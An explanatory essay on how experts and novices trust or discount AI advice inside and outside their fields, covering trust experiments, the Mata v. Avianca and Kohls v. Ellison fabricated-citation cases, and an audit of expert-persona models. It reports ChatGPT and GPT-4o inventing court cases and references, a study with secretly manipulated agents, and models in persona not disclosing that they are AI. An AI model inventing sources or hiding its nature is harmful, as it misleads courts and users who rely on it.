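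The experts tended to trust the agent more, with a correlation of 0.51 between the expertise and trust scores. Seven of the eight experts fell into the high-trust group, compared with seven of the twelve novices. This fits poorly with the idea that people are wary of AI in subjects they know because they have seen it fail there. Most of these experts were comfortable with the AI's data science, unlike Crichton's reader, who was exasperated by the newspaper's physics.

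The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. With 20 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A quarter of the items in the expertise score concern how often people use AI for data science, and people who trust AI presumably use it more, which would produce some correlation even if skill had nothing to do with trust. In the published trust scores, where the average participant scores 0, the product managers averaged 0.79, the data scientists 0.05, the engineers −0.23 and the designers −0.61. The people who do data science for a living were thus in the middle, and much of the correlation comes from the product managers' high trust and the designers' low trust.

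One of those designers had the lowest trust score of all. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," this participant said, and later handed in a notebook that was 63% complete, with a confidence rating of 1 out of 5. Relying heavily on AI in an outside field fits the Gell-Mann story's prediction, but this participant still remembered that AI makes mistakes. With half an hour and no knowledge of the subject, their only alternative was to hand in nothing.

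Novices also tended to overstate their own involvement. Participants used the same five-point scale to rate how involved they are when they work with AI. Seven of the twelve novices claimed more involvement than the researchers observed and none claimed less, with an average overstatement of about one point. The experts' ratings were, on average, close to what the researchers observed. Part of the novices' error may be an honest mistake, because the question asked about their usual work and this task was outside it. Someone who supervises AI carefully in their own field may expect to do the same elsewhere and then find that there is little they can supervise.

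Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses, which seems right because they studied only 20 people from one company doing one task. Like the X-ray experiments, the study compares different people on one subject, so it cannot show whether the same expert behaves differently outside their own field.

### Consultants with ChatGPT

An earlier and much larger experiment gives firmer numbers, though for an older model. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to do data-science tasks with or without ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4 (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). Both groups received a short training, one in using ChatGPT and the other in using Google and programming websites. Each consultant got two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each. Of the 986 who signed up, 487 finished both. As a benchmark, 44 BCG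 data scientists also did the tasks without AI.

In the coding task, consultants wrote a program to clean and combine two sets of sales data. In the statistics task, they had to correct a flawed analysis and interpret charts. In the prediction task, they used past international football results to estimate how predictable each match was, as a basis for betting-style investments. The task designers made sure that ChatGPT would get all three wrong on its own. The table shows how many percentage points each group fell below the data scientists.

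| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT, competent coders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

ChatGPT helped on every task, and it helped most with coding. Consultants regularly clean data with tools that need no programming, so they knew what the result should look like even though they could not write the code. In BCG's own account of the experiment, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities*, Sack, Krayer and colleagues (2024) consider this knowledge critical, because without it a person cannot see even obvious errors. A person may be able to check an answer in a field where they could not produce one. The participants in the attrition study mostly lacked both skills.

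Prediction was the one task ChatGPT handled badly. It tended to misunderstand the goal when consultants pasted in the whole task. Sack and colleagues write that consultants with ChatGPT were more likely to be led astray than those without it. They give no figure for this, and the average result points the other way, since the ChatGPT group came 17 points closer to the data scientists' answers. Both can be true if ChatGPT misled some consultants but helped more of them. The consultants also had little to lose from bad advice because they were working outside their field. An earlier BCG experiment used tasks that consultants could do on their own. Where GPT-4 fell short of expert level, those who used it did worse than those who worked without it. Bad AI advice can do more harm in people's own field, where they would otherwise have got the answer right.

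The consultants who already knew some coding did better with ChatGPT, even on tasks that required no coding. Without ChatGPT, they were about 47 points below the data scientists on the prediction task, no better than the other consultants. With it, they were 20 points below. Coding experience therefore seems to have helped them use the tool rather than solve the problem directly. Sack and colleagues suggest that programmers learn to break a problem into parts that they can check one at a time. This explanation is plausible and resembles what the careful experts did in the attrition study. However, the experiment did not test it, and the consultants rated their own coding ability.

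Afterwards, all the consultants answered five technical questions without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others, so they had not gained lasting data science skills. Wiles and colleagues also asked the consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven unrelated problems, including a game of tic-tac-toe and the splitting of a restaurant bill. GPT-4 could not solve four of the seven, and consultants who had worked with ChatGPT rated its chances on each of those four 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did.

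This is evidence of transfer, because people were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, and using it for data science raised their trust in it for other things. The groups were equally optimistic about two of the three problems that GPT-4 could solve, so the extra trust was mostly in its ability to solve problems it couldn't. The increase might have come from the training session rather than the tasks, because the ChatGPT group had both. ChatGPT also mostly helped, and its users would have missed many of its errors in a field they didn't know, so the result doesn't show what experts would conclude after watching it fail in their own field. But it does mean that trust can spread between subjects without people forgetting errors they have seen. Someone who gets good results from a chatbot in one unfamiliar field has a reason, though a poor one, to expect them in another.

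The extra trust did not clearly harm anyone's work. Consultants who had overestimated ChatGPT before the experiment gained slightly less from it than the rest, but still gained a lot. As with the 20 professionals, trust in the AI had little to do with the quality of people's work.

### Does expertise carry over, or mislead?

An expert working in an unfamiliar field keeps some general habits, such as checking sources and asking for evidence. There are two main arguments that these habits give the expert no advantage over a complete beginner.

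In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the title term for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. His example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne holds that expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and the skills to evaluate it. Trespassers often assume that their skills carry over, but he argues that they usually have no record of good judgment in the new field to support this, and that general rules of thinking are of little use without background knowledge. For example, a person who knows nothing about a subject cannot follow the good advice to consider other explanations, because they cannot come up with any. People who lack knowledge are also badly placed to notice that they lack it.

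The missing label illustrates the point about background knowledge. Any careful professional would agree that overly good results are suspicious, but to apply this to a model with 95% accuracy, they have to know that 95% is too good for predicting who will quit a job.

Trespassing explains over-reliance on AI less well. Trespassers are overconfident in their own judgment, so they should reject a chatbot's right answers as readily as they accept its wrong ones. Pauling, for example, did not defer to the medical establishment. But several of the novices in the attrition study said openly that they were out of their depth, and let the agent decide for that reason. If they made a mistake, it was in choosing whom to defer to. Ballantyne recommends that trespassers work with someone who knows the other field, and a chatbot can easily look like such a colleague. In *Mind the guardrails*, a more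 sympathetic treatment of trespassing, Levy and Varley argue that a justified trespasser must have a good sense of how to defer and to whom. Outsiders have little to base that sense on if their only evidence of a chatbot's competence is what the chatbot tells them.

Ballantyne's evidence also suggests that expertise can still help outside a person's own field. In one experiment, historians and high-school students had to work out what happened at the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still beat the students. Distance from one's field seems to matter with AI too. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a British firm in which employees planned and wrote web articles, some with an AI tool. According to Fortune (2026), the outsiders were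 marketing specialists, who do related work, and data scientists and software developers, who do not. The tool did more to close the gap with the firm's regular writers for the marketing specialists than for the other outsiders. Even with AI, the data scientists' technical training did not make up for their distance from this kind of work.

The other argument is that knowing about AI makes people overconfident in what they produce with it, and experts who use AI a lot in their own field may carry that overconfidence into other fields. It rests on an experiment in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), in which 246 people used ChatGPT-4o to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test, then estimated how many they had got right. Participants averaged about 13, three more than a comparable group without AI, but overestimated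 their scores by four. Those who rated their technical knowledge of AI highly were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second experiment, which paid 452 people for accurate estimates, found the same pattern.

According to Aalto University, where several of the researchers work, most people sent ChatGPT only one message per problem, often just a copy of the question. Weak performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but with ChatGPT this pattern disappeared, and nearly everyone overestimated how well they did. This is probably because they all handed in much the same ChatGPT answers, which sounded equally convincing whether right or wrong.

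This is at most suggestive about experts working outside their field. The problems required no knowledge of law, so no participant was working inside or outside their own field. The questionnaire measured only knowledge of AI. Participants filled it in after the 20 problems, so those who felt they had done well may have rated their AI skills higher as a result. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything. And someone who thinks they got 17 right hasn't necessarily accepted more wrong answers than someone with a lower estimate, since two people could accept the same answers and differ only in how confident they are about them.

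The results from the 20 professionals are mixed on this point. In line with the Aalto finding, those who trusted AI most were the most confident in their output, though it was no better than anyone else's. But only the novices misjudged how much they were leaving to the agent, even though the experts' scores partly reflected heavier use of AI.

The limited evidence on teaching AI literacy doesn't show that it increases overconfidence, as it should if AI literacy causes overconfidence. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but a 2025 study it cites found that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

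## Invented court citations filed by lawyers and an expert witness

Most mistakes that professionals make with AI never become public. Court filings are an exception, because the other side has a reason to look up every reference, and when one doesn't exist, the judge often writes an account of how it got there. Two of these accounts allow a comparison between a lawyer working largely outside his usual practice and a scholar of misinformation writing about his own subject.

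### A state-court lawyer with a federal question

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed the case in state court, but Avianca moved it to federal court because a treaty, the Montreal Convention, covers injuries on international flights. The airline argued that Mata had missed the treaty's two-year deadline. Schwartz wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and he needed precedents. In 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm over the resulting brief.

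Schwartz had litigated for about 30 years, and he told the court that he had practiced only in state courts. Nobody at the firm claimed that he had ever dealt with the Montreal Convention or with bankruptcy stays, the automatic halt to lawsuits against a bankrupt company. The firm's lawyers described him as "completely unfamiliar" with the bankruptcy question. He could not appear in that federal court, so LoDuca signed the papers.

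Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before. He knew of it from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He turned to it because the firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any case law. He then repeatedly asked for cases and ended up with six court decisions that do not exist.

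An aviation lawyer would have had several chances to notice the errors. ChatGPT's first answer included the advice that the deadline depends on the country where the passenger sues, but courts have generally held that the treaty is meant to set a uniform deadline. One of the invented decisions, *Varghese*, relied on a 2008 appeals-court ruling, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The real *Zicherman* is a 1996 Supreme Court decision about an older treaty and has nothing to do with bankruptcy.

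A reader could spot other warning signs without knowing anything about aviation. In the version of *Varghese* that the lawyers later gave the court, a claim over the death of George Varghese turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz also knew of free websites where anyone can type in a citation and read the decision. The brief's subject was outside his field, but checking it required looking up cases, which is basic work for any litigator.

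Schwartz looked for *Varghese* but couldn't find it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own", so he assumed that the decision was unpublished or hard to access. Someone who believes that a tool can only find cases, not invent them, would blame the search when a case doesn't turn up. Castel could not tell whether Schwartz searched before filing the first brief on March 1 or only before a second filing on April 25.

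Castel accepted only part of Schwartz's account. Schwartz said that until an order of May 4 he could not imagine ChatGPT producing multiple fictitious cases. By then he had read a brief in which Avianca's lawyers said they could not find most of the cases, and two court orders demanding copies. He also gave conflicting accounts of asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. In May he suggested that its answer had reassured him, and in June that it had confirmed his suspicions. Castel rejected the claim about May 4 and found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith. Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT could not invent cases is therefore fairly credible for the first brief, but by April ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for his behavior.

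LoDuca checked none of the cases either. He read the brief for its flow and relied on Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years, even though he knew Schwartz did not practice in federal court. LoDuca extended trust based on a long record in one field to another where Schwartz had no record, but he was trusting a person rather than a chatbot.

The case is a clear example of over-reliance in an outside field, but not of Gell-Mann amnesia, because Schwartz had no earlier experience of ChatGPT's errors to forget. It also doesn't show that he would have done better in his own field. In a New York injury case he would have known more law, but he would also have had a database that covered it, so he might not have used ChatGPT at all.

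### A misinformation scholar on deepfakes

Jeff Hancock, a communication professor at Stanford University who studies misinformation, did not have the excuse of unfamiliarity. Minnesota had restricted the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to influence elections, and two plaintiffs challenged the law on free speech grounds. The state's attorney general hired Hancock to explain the dangers of deepfakes. His November 2024 declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

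According to the law firm Dechert's (2024) summary of his explanation, Hancock had written bullet points and asked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to turn them into paragraphs. He had typed "[cite]" in the bullet points as a reminder to add a reference later. GPT-4o replaced the reminder with invented references, so nothing in the draft showed that he still had to add real ones.

One of the affected passages, printed by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cites "Hwang et al., 2023" for a study in which people who knew about deepfakes still had trouble telling real content from manipulated content. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* gives the title of one of the missing articles as "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity". Both citations look like ordinary work in the field, and no scholar knows every paper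 on a busy subject.

Hancock still stood by the claims, including those with invented sources. If those claims were true, his knowledge of deepfakes, which might have helped him notice a false claim, gave him no reason to suspect the references. Knowing a field may even make readers less likely to check a reference, because they have little need to look up evidence for a claim they already believe. A skeptical outsider might have looked for Hwang's paper to see whether the claim was true. The plaintiffs' lawyers did try to trace the references, and exposed the problem.

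In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* and refused to let the attorney general file a corrected one. She accepted that the errors were unintentional, praised the prompt admission and did not dispute his expertise. But she wrote that citing invented sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She admitted a declaration on the same subject from another professor, Jevin West. In February 2026, an appeals court declined, for unrelated reasons, to block the law. Moreno (2026) reported in *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes* that one plaintiff had waited too long to seek emergency relief and the other lacked standing.

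Provinzino was particularly troubled that Hancock usually checks citations with reference software when he writes academic articles but had not done so for a document under oath. This suggests that he normally avoids false references by running this check, and that his expertise alone was not enough when he skipped it. He had relevant knowledge but did not apply it, like the experts who left their data science to an agent and could not explain the result.

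Hancock's case also fits poorly with the usual account of Gell-Mann amnesia, which begins with an expert noticing errors in their own field. An expert who misses those errors has no bad experience to make them cautious in other fields, and may end up trusting the chatbot more than it deserves.

### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Both incidents became famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often experts skip such checks. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), a small study of scientists, gives a better idea. It recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center, with between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and wrote twelve questions about them, which a language model answered from the text of the papers. In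 two-hour sessions, the scientists first commented aloud on the answers as they read, pointing out whatever seemed wrong, then went through them again with a checklist of possible errors.

All ten readers compared the answers with the papers. One objected that the model's explanation of a diffractive optic, which works by diffraction, had added reflection, refraction and absorption. Another pointed out that the model had misinterpreted a question about "nominal operation" of a crash-safety system, since a crash is by definition not nominal. But only one of the ten checked the citations without prompting.

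The table shows how many scientists noted certain errors in each part of the session. The zero in the second column probably means that everyone had already reported that kind of error.

| Error | Noted without prompting | Noted with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
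| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The jump from one to eight is large, although the paper's text names only five of the eight. The invented citation details included wrong authors, journals and dates, and at least some of the references were to the scientists' own work. One participant noticed a problem only because the model had got that participant's name wrong. The scientists could have corrected these details from memory or by checking a paper's first page, so ignorance of the subject cannot explain why they missed them.

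Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know that models often invent citations, and that checking bibliographic details is a burden in a short session. The first explanation fits Schwartz, who did not think ChatGPT could invent a case, but it fits Hancock less well, given his subject. The second probably applies widely, because the scientists found even the 34-question checklist tiring, and someone preparing a real document has other work to do.

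The study was an easier test than ordinary work because the scientists knew that their task was to find faults. It was also less realistic, because nobody would suffer if they missed one. The scientists might have checked the references before putting them in a paper of their own. The model, Mixtral-8x7B, was small and is now old, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current chatbots. The finding about what experts look at depends less on the model, but ten people from one research center are too few to estimate how common the habit is.

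In an earlier part of the same project, a model described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. An AI specialist who reviewed the answer noted that it lacked important details. The NASA expert specified that it left out the main series of tests, from which the engineers had learned most about improving the array. Knowledge of the field made the criticism much more precise, but it did not lead most of the experts in the later sessions to look at the references.

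People with technical knowledge of computers can also miss risks. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with AI agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Each person received one of three kinds of warning. The table shows the percentage who noticed a risk, with the number of people in brackets.

| Warning | IT professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 6.8% (69) | 9.6% (114) |
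| A reminder with every response | 18.4% (29) | 21.5% (31) |
| An alert that interrupts the task | 22.2% (21) | 26.5% (39) |

The IT professionals noticed less in all three groups, but with so few people, chance could explain the gaps. The group sizes are also uncertain. The numbers in the table add up to 183, 60 and 60 for the three kinds of warning, but elsewhere the paper gives totals of 101, 103 and 99.

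### What a count of court cases can show

*Mata v. Avianca* was an early case involving invented citations, and such cases are now common. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of them. According to the company Vaquill (2026), the database listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

The number is a count of legal decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. Other lists use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the British barrister Matthew Lee (2026),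 includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The 2,184 cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-assisted research, including those with no errors. Charlotin says the database does not track all use of AI in court filings, or even all fake citations. It also leaves out invented cases that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up. A rising count could mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check it less, or that courts have become better at catching fake citations.

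UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates don't measure how often errors reach court, because a careful lawyer removes them before filing.

The database is also poorly suited to comparing work inside and outside a person's field. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that those who file such documents include litigants representing themselves, for whom law is usually an outside field. The totals also do not separate lawyers working in their usual area from those who, like Schwartz, were working outside it.

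Sorting the lawyers by whether they were working in their usual area would not show where invented citations are more frequent without the number of AI-assisted filings in each group. Suppose lawyers filed 95,000 AI-assisted documents in their usual area and 5,000 outside it, and courts found invented citations in 950 of the first group and 150 of the second. A list of cases would contain more than six times as many from lawyers working in their usual area, but the rate would be 1% there and 3% outside it. The real rate could be higher in either group.

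Opposing lawyers gain by exposing an invented case in a brief, and the judge may publish the finding. An invented reference in a hospital's internal report faces no such scrutiny. Even if many more lawyers than doctors were caught citing invented sources, that would be weak evidence that doctors check their sources more carefully. A fair comparison would check every reference in a random sample of AI-assisted documents from each profession, and record whether the person responsible for each document was working in their usual field.

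## Experts who discount good advice, and AI systems that decline to answer

The lawyers and the misinformation scholar accepted references they should have rejected, but experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. This is harder to notice, since courts don't write opinions about professionals who ignore correct suggestions. Being hard on an AI can also look like good judgment, as with the radiologists who rated its advice below a colleague's.

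People who rely little on an AI can still misjudge how accurate it is. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who expects it to be right half the time is off by 30 percentage points, while someone who expects it always to be right is off by only 20.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show a downside of extra wariness. They had 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. Participants judged 20 cases alone and 80 with a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right in 80% of the cases. The table averages results from the four rounds with AI.

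| | Trained tutors | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Wrong when the AI was right (under-reliance) | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| Correct overall with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Correct overall without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The tutors avoided more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its right answers. They scored 0.56 on discrimination, where guessing gives 0.5, and the others scored 0.55, so the tutors were warier but not much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. With an AI that is usually right, this wariness lowers their score. If both groups kept the same habits, the tutors would do better than the others only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, more than either group did.

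The tutors may not have been experts in this task. They did no better than the others when working alone, their average age was 22, and everyone took the same short lesson on praise beforehand. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who do know more than the AI.

Experts in another study also erred more often by rejecting AI advice than by accepting it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that expert players of a question-answering game under-relied on AI in 3.9% of opportunities and over-relied on it in 1.7%. This comparison depends on the AI's accuracy, though, because when an AI is nearly always right, people have many chances to reject a right answer and few to accept a wrong one.

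### National security professionals and an algorithm

Evidence that experts discount algorithms is older than ChatGPT. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 lay people recruited online. Participants made an estimate, saw advice and then made a final estimate. Everyone received the same advice on each question, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were accurate, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

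The researchers measured reliance as weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

One of the tasks was to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 149. The weight on advice is (149 − 143) ÷ (163 − 143) = 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Ignoring the advice would give 0% and adopting it fully would give 100%. The man weighed 164 pounds, so this person's error fell from 21 pounds to 15. Moving halfway to the advice, to 153, would have cut it to 11.

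When people get advice from one other person who is about as good at the task, the usual benchmark is to move halfway from their own estimate to the adviser's. They typically move only 30% to 35% of the way. An expert who is more accurate than the adviser has good reason to move less than half. If the two people's errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight on advice, meaning the fraction of the way to move, is the square of the person's own typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. An expert whose errors are typically half as large as the adviser's should therefore move only 20% of the way. A low weight on advice is under-reliance only if the expert is not accurate enough, relative to the adviser, to justify it.

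Many decisions, such as a diagnosis or a multiple-choice answer, can only be kept or changed, so there is no distance to measure. For these, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

The professionals gave all advice a weight below 30%, however it was labeled. Lay people gave it more weight, especially when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The other three tasks were forecasts, and the researchers measured their error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. An 80% forecast for something that then happens scores 0.08.

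| Question | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Would a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| Would the UK formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

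Lay people's final forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but about equally accurate when it was labeled as coming from people. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm. That is plausible, but the study used only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. The advice had an average Brier score of 0.68 across the three forecasts, worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. With other events, ignoring the algorithm might have reduced the professionals' accuracy more, or improved it.

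The groups differed in gender as well as expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, compared with about half of the lay people. The professionals reported making forecasts at work only moderately often, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the lay people.

Unusually, the experiment gave the same experts tasks inside and outside their field. The researchers expected the professionals to feel expert about sanctions and Brexit, but no more expert than anyone else about Tesla's sales or a stranger's weight. The professionals discounted advice across the four tasks combined, although under the popular claim about chatbots they should have relied on it heavily for the last two. This looks more like a general habit of trusting their own judgment than a response to what they knew, but the published analysis does not test whether advice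 changed their answers more outside their field than inside it.

Lay people also rely too little on algorithms. In a further experiment, people read that an algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 others. They should have adopted the advice almost entirely, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it.

### Insect experts and early errors

The forecasters had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested how seeing mistakes affects people's trust. They showed participants 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each labelled with a species name, with the parts of the picture that supported the name highlighted. The names supposedly came from an image-recognition system, but an entomologist had written them, and 21 of the 40 were wrong. Some participants saw all the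 correct names first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

The final analysis covered 111 people. Half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest were mostly computing students with little or no knowledge of insects.

The order made no clear difference to the novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy either way, probably because they could not identify many of the errors. It mattered a great deal to the people with training. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of 28 described this change afterwards. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly, even though the system then got 19 names in a row right. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen, and 11 said they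 had not trusted the system at all. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

Low trust is reasonable when a system is wrong more than half the time, and the trained participants were clearly better than the novices at noticing this. But they were not well calibrated. Everyone saw the same 40 answers, so the order should not have affected estimates of overall accuracy, yet the trained participants gave higher estimates when the correct names came first.

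This is the opposite of amnesia, since the experts remembered the errors even after the system stopped making them. But the experiment covered only insects, and the same experts might have trusted the system with birds. It also measured trust rather than whether anyone would have acted on the names.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

If seeing errors discourages experts from relying on an AI, one remedy is for the AI to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tests how people react to abstention itself, separately from any improvement in the advice.

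The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest a retirement account or which credit card to choose. Each question had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never received feedback on whether their choices were good.

About half of the participants, chosen at random, received AI advice on every question. The others saw only "No advice available" on two of questions three to six. These participants had read that the AI offered recommendations only when they would be highly valuable, but the researchers had chosen the two questions at random, regardless of difficulty or the AI's confidence. On the last two questions, the AI advised everyone to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers counted how many did.

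Expertise in this experiment means perceived expertise, which the researchers measured but did not manipulate. Before starting, participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on three statements, such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment." The researchers classified the 115 people with the highest average ratings, about the top quarter, as experts. The table covers the last two questions.

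| | Experts, AI always advised | Experts, AI sometimes silent | Others, AI always advised | Others, AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| First answer good | 65% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Final answer good | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

When the AI declined to answer some questions, acceptance of its advice rose by 15 points among self-rated experts and fell by 5 among the others. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, but the drop among the others could be due to chance. The difference was no longer significant under two looser definitions of an expert, and it grew under stricter ones.

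The silences seem to have kept experts from becoming less willing to accept advice, rather than made them more willing. On questions where an expert's first answer was poor, the two groups accepted the advice at similar rates before the first silence, 61% with the AI that was sometimes silent and 57% with the other. Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41%.

Surprisingly, experts turned away from an AI that had given them no bad advice. The researchers attribute this to the fatigue of constantly weighing advice. Experts did report less mental effort with the AI that was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance. Another possibility is that the advice looked bad. Where one AI was silent, the other told people to choose a different good option, even if they had already chosen well. An expert could easily take that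 for a mistake. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but only 55 experts used the AI that always advised, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

### More right answers, or just more acceptance?

Self-rated experts ended up with more good answers when the AI sometimes declined to answer (87%) than when it always answered (78%). Part of this lead existed before they saw the advice, since 71% of their first answers were good, compared with 65% among experts whose AI always answered. But they also corrected more of their poor first answers, about 55% compared with 37%. Among the remaining participants, the AI's silences lowered the share of poor first answers corrected from about 74% to 63%. These estimates are based on rounded figures and assume that almost nobody gave up a good answer for a poor one.

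The extra acceptance led experts to better answers, but this was almost inevitable because all the advice was correct. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the experts became better at telling good advice from bad. If one of the last two recommendations had been wrong, they might have accepted it more often too. Acceptance rose more after poor first answers than after good ones, which the researchers see as a hint of better judgment. However, the difference between the two rises is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence that experts became more selective.

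The experts trusted the AI's advice more than the others did but followed it less. On the last two questions, they rated their confidence in its recommendations at 77 out of 100 on average, while the others rated theirs at 67. This is probably because the experts also trusted themselves more. They rated their own first answers at 69, only 8 points below the AI's recommendations, while the others rated theirs at 47, 20 points below. People seem to decide by comparing the AI with themselves, so an expert can reject advice without having a low opinion of the AI.

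### Candor in one field and trust in another

An AI can also disclose its limits by saying that it is not a human professional. Diep (2025), in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, suggests that this could backfire. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about savings by saying that it is an AI and recommending a licensed adviser, then later answer the same person's question about medical symptoms confidently and without a warning. The person may conclude that the chatbot warns people when it lacks expertise, so the medical answer must be sound.

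Diep calls this "reverse Gell-Mann amnesia". Good experience with an AI in one field makes users trust it more in another, where it has not been shown to be reliable. In Crichton's story, bad experience in one field fails to lower trust in another. Unlike Crichton's version, Diep's does not require the user to be an expert in anything.

A made-up example shows how the inference could go wrong. A user believes that 20% of a chatbot's answers are unreliable, and that the chatbot attaches a warning to 80% of those and to none of the rest. Of 100 answers, 16 would then carry a warning and 84 would not, and only 4 of the 84 would be unreliable. The user can reasonably conclude that an answer without a warning has about a 5% chance of being unreliable. But if the chatbot never gives warnings about medicine, the lack of a warning on a medical answer is not evidence of reliability, and the chance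 is still 20%.

To see whether AI models are this inconsistent, Diep audited 16 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner, a classical musician and an AI assistant, and also with no assigned role. In all six conditions, Diep asked four increasingly probing questions about the model's expertise, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge, and repeated each question 50 times, for a total of 19,200 answers. Another AI model judged whether each answer disclosed that the speaker was an AI, and agreed with Diep's judgment on 191 of 200 answers.

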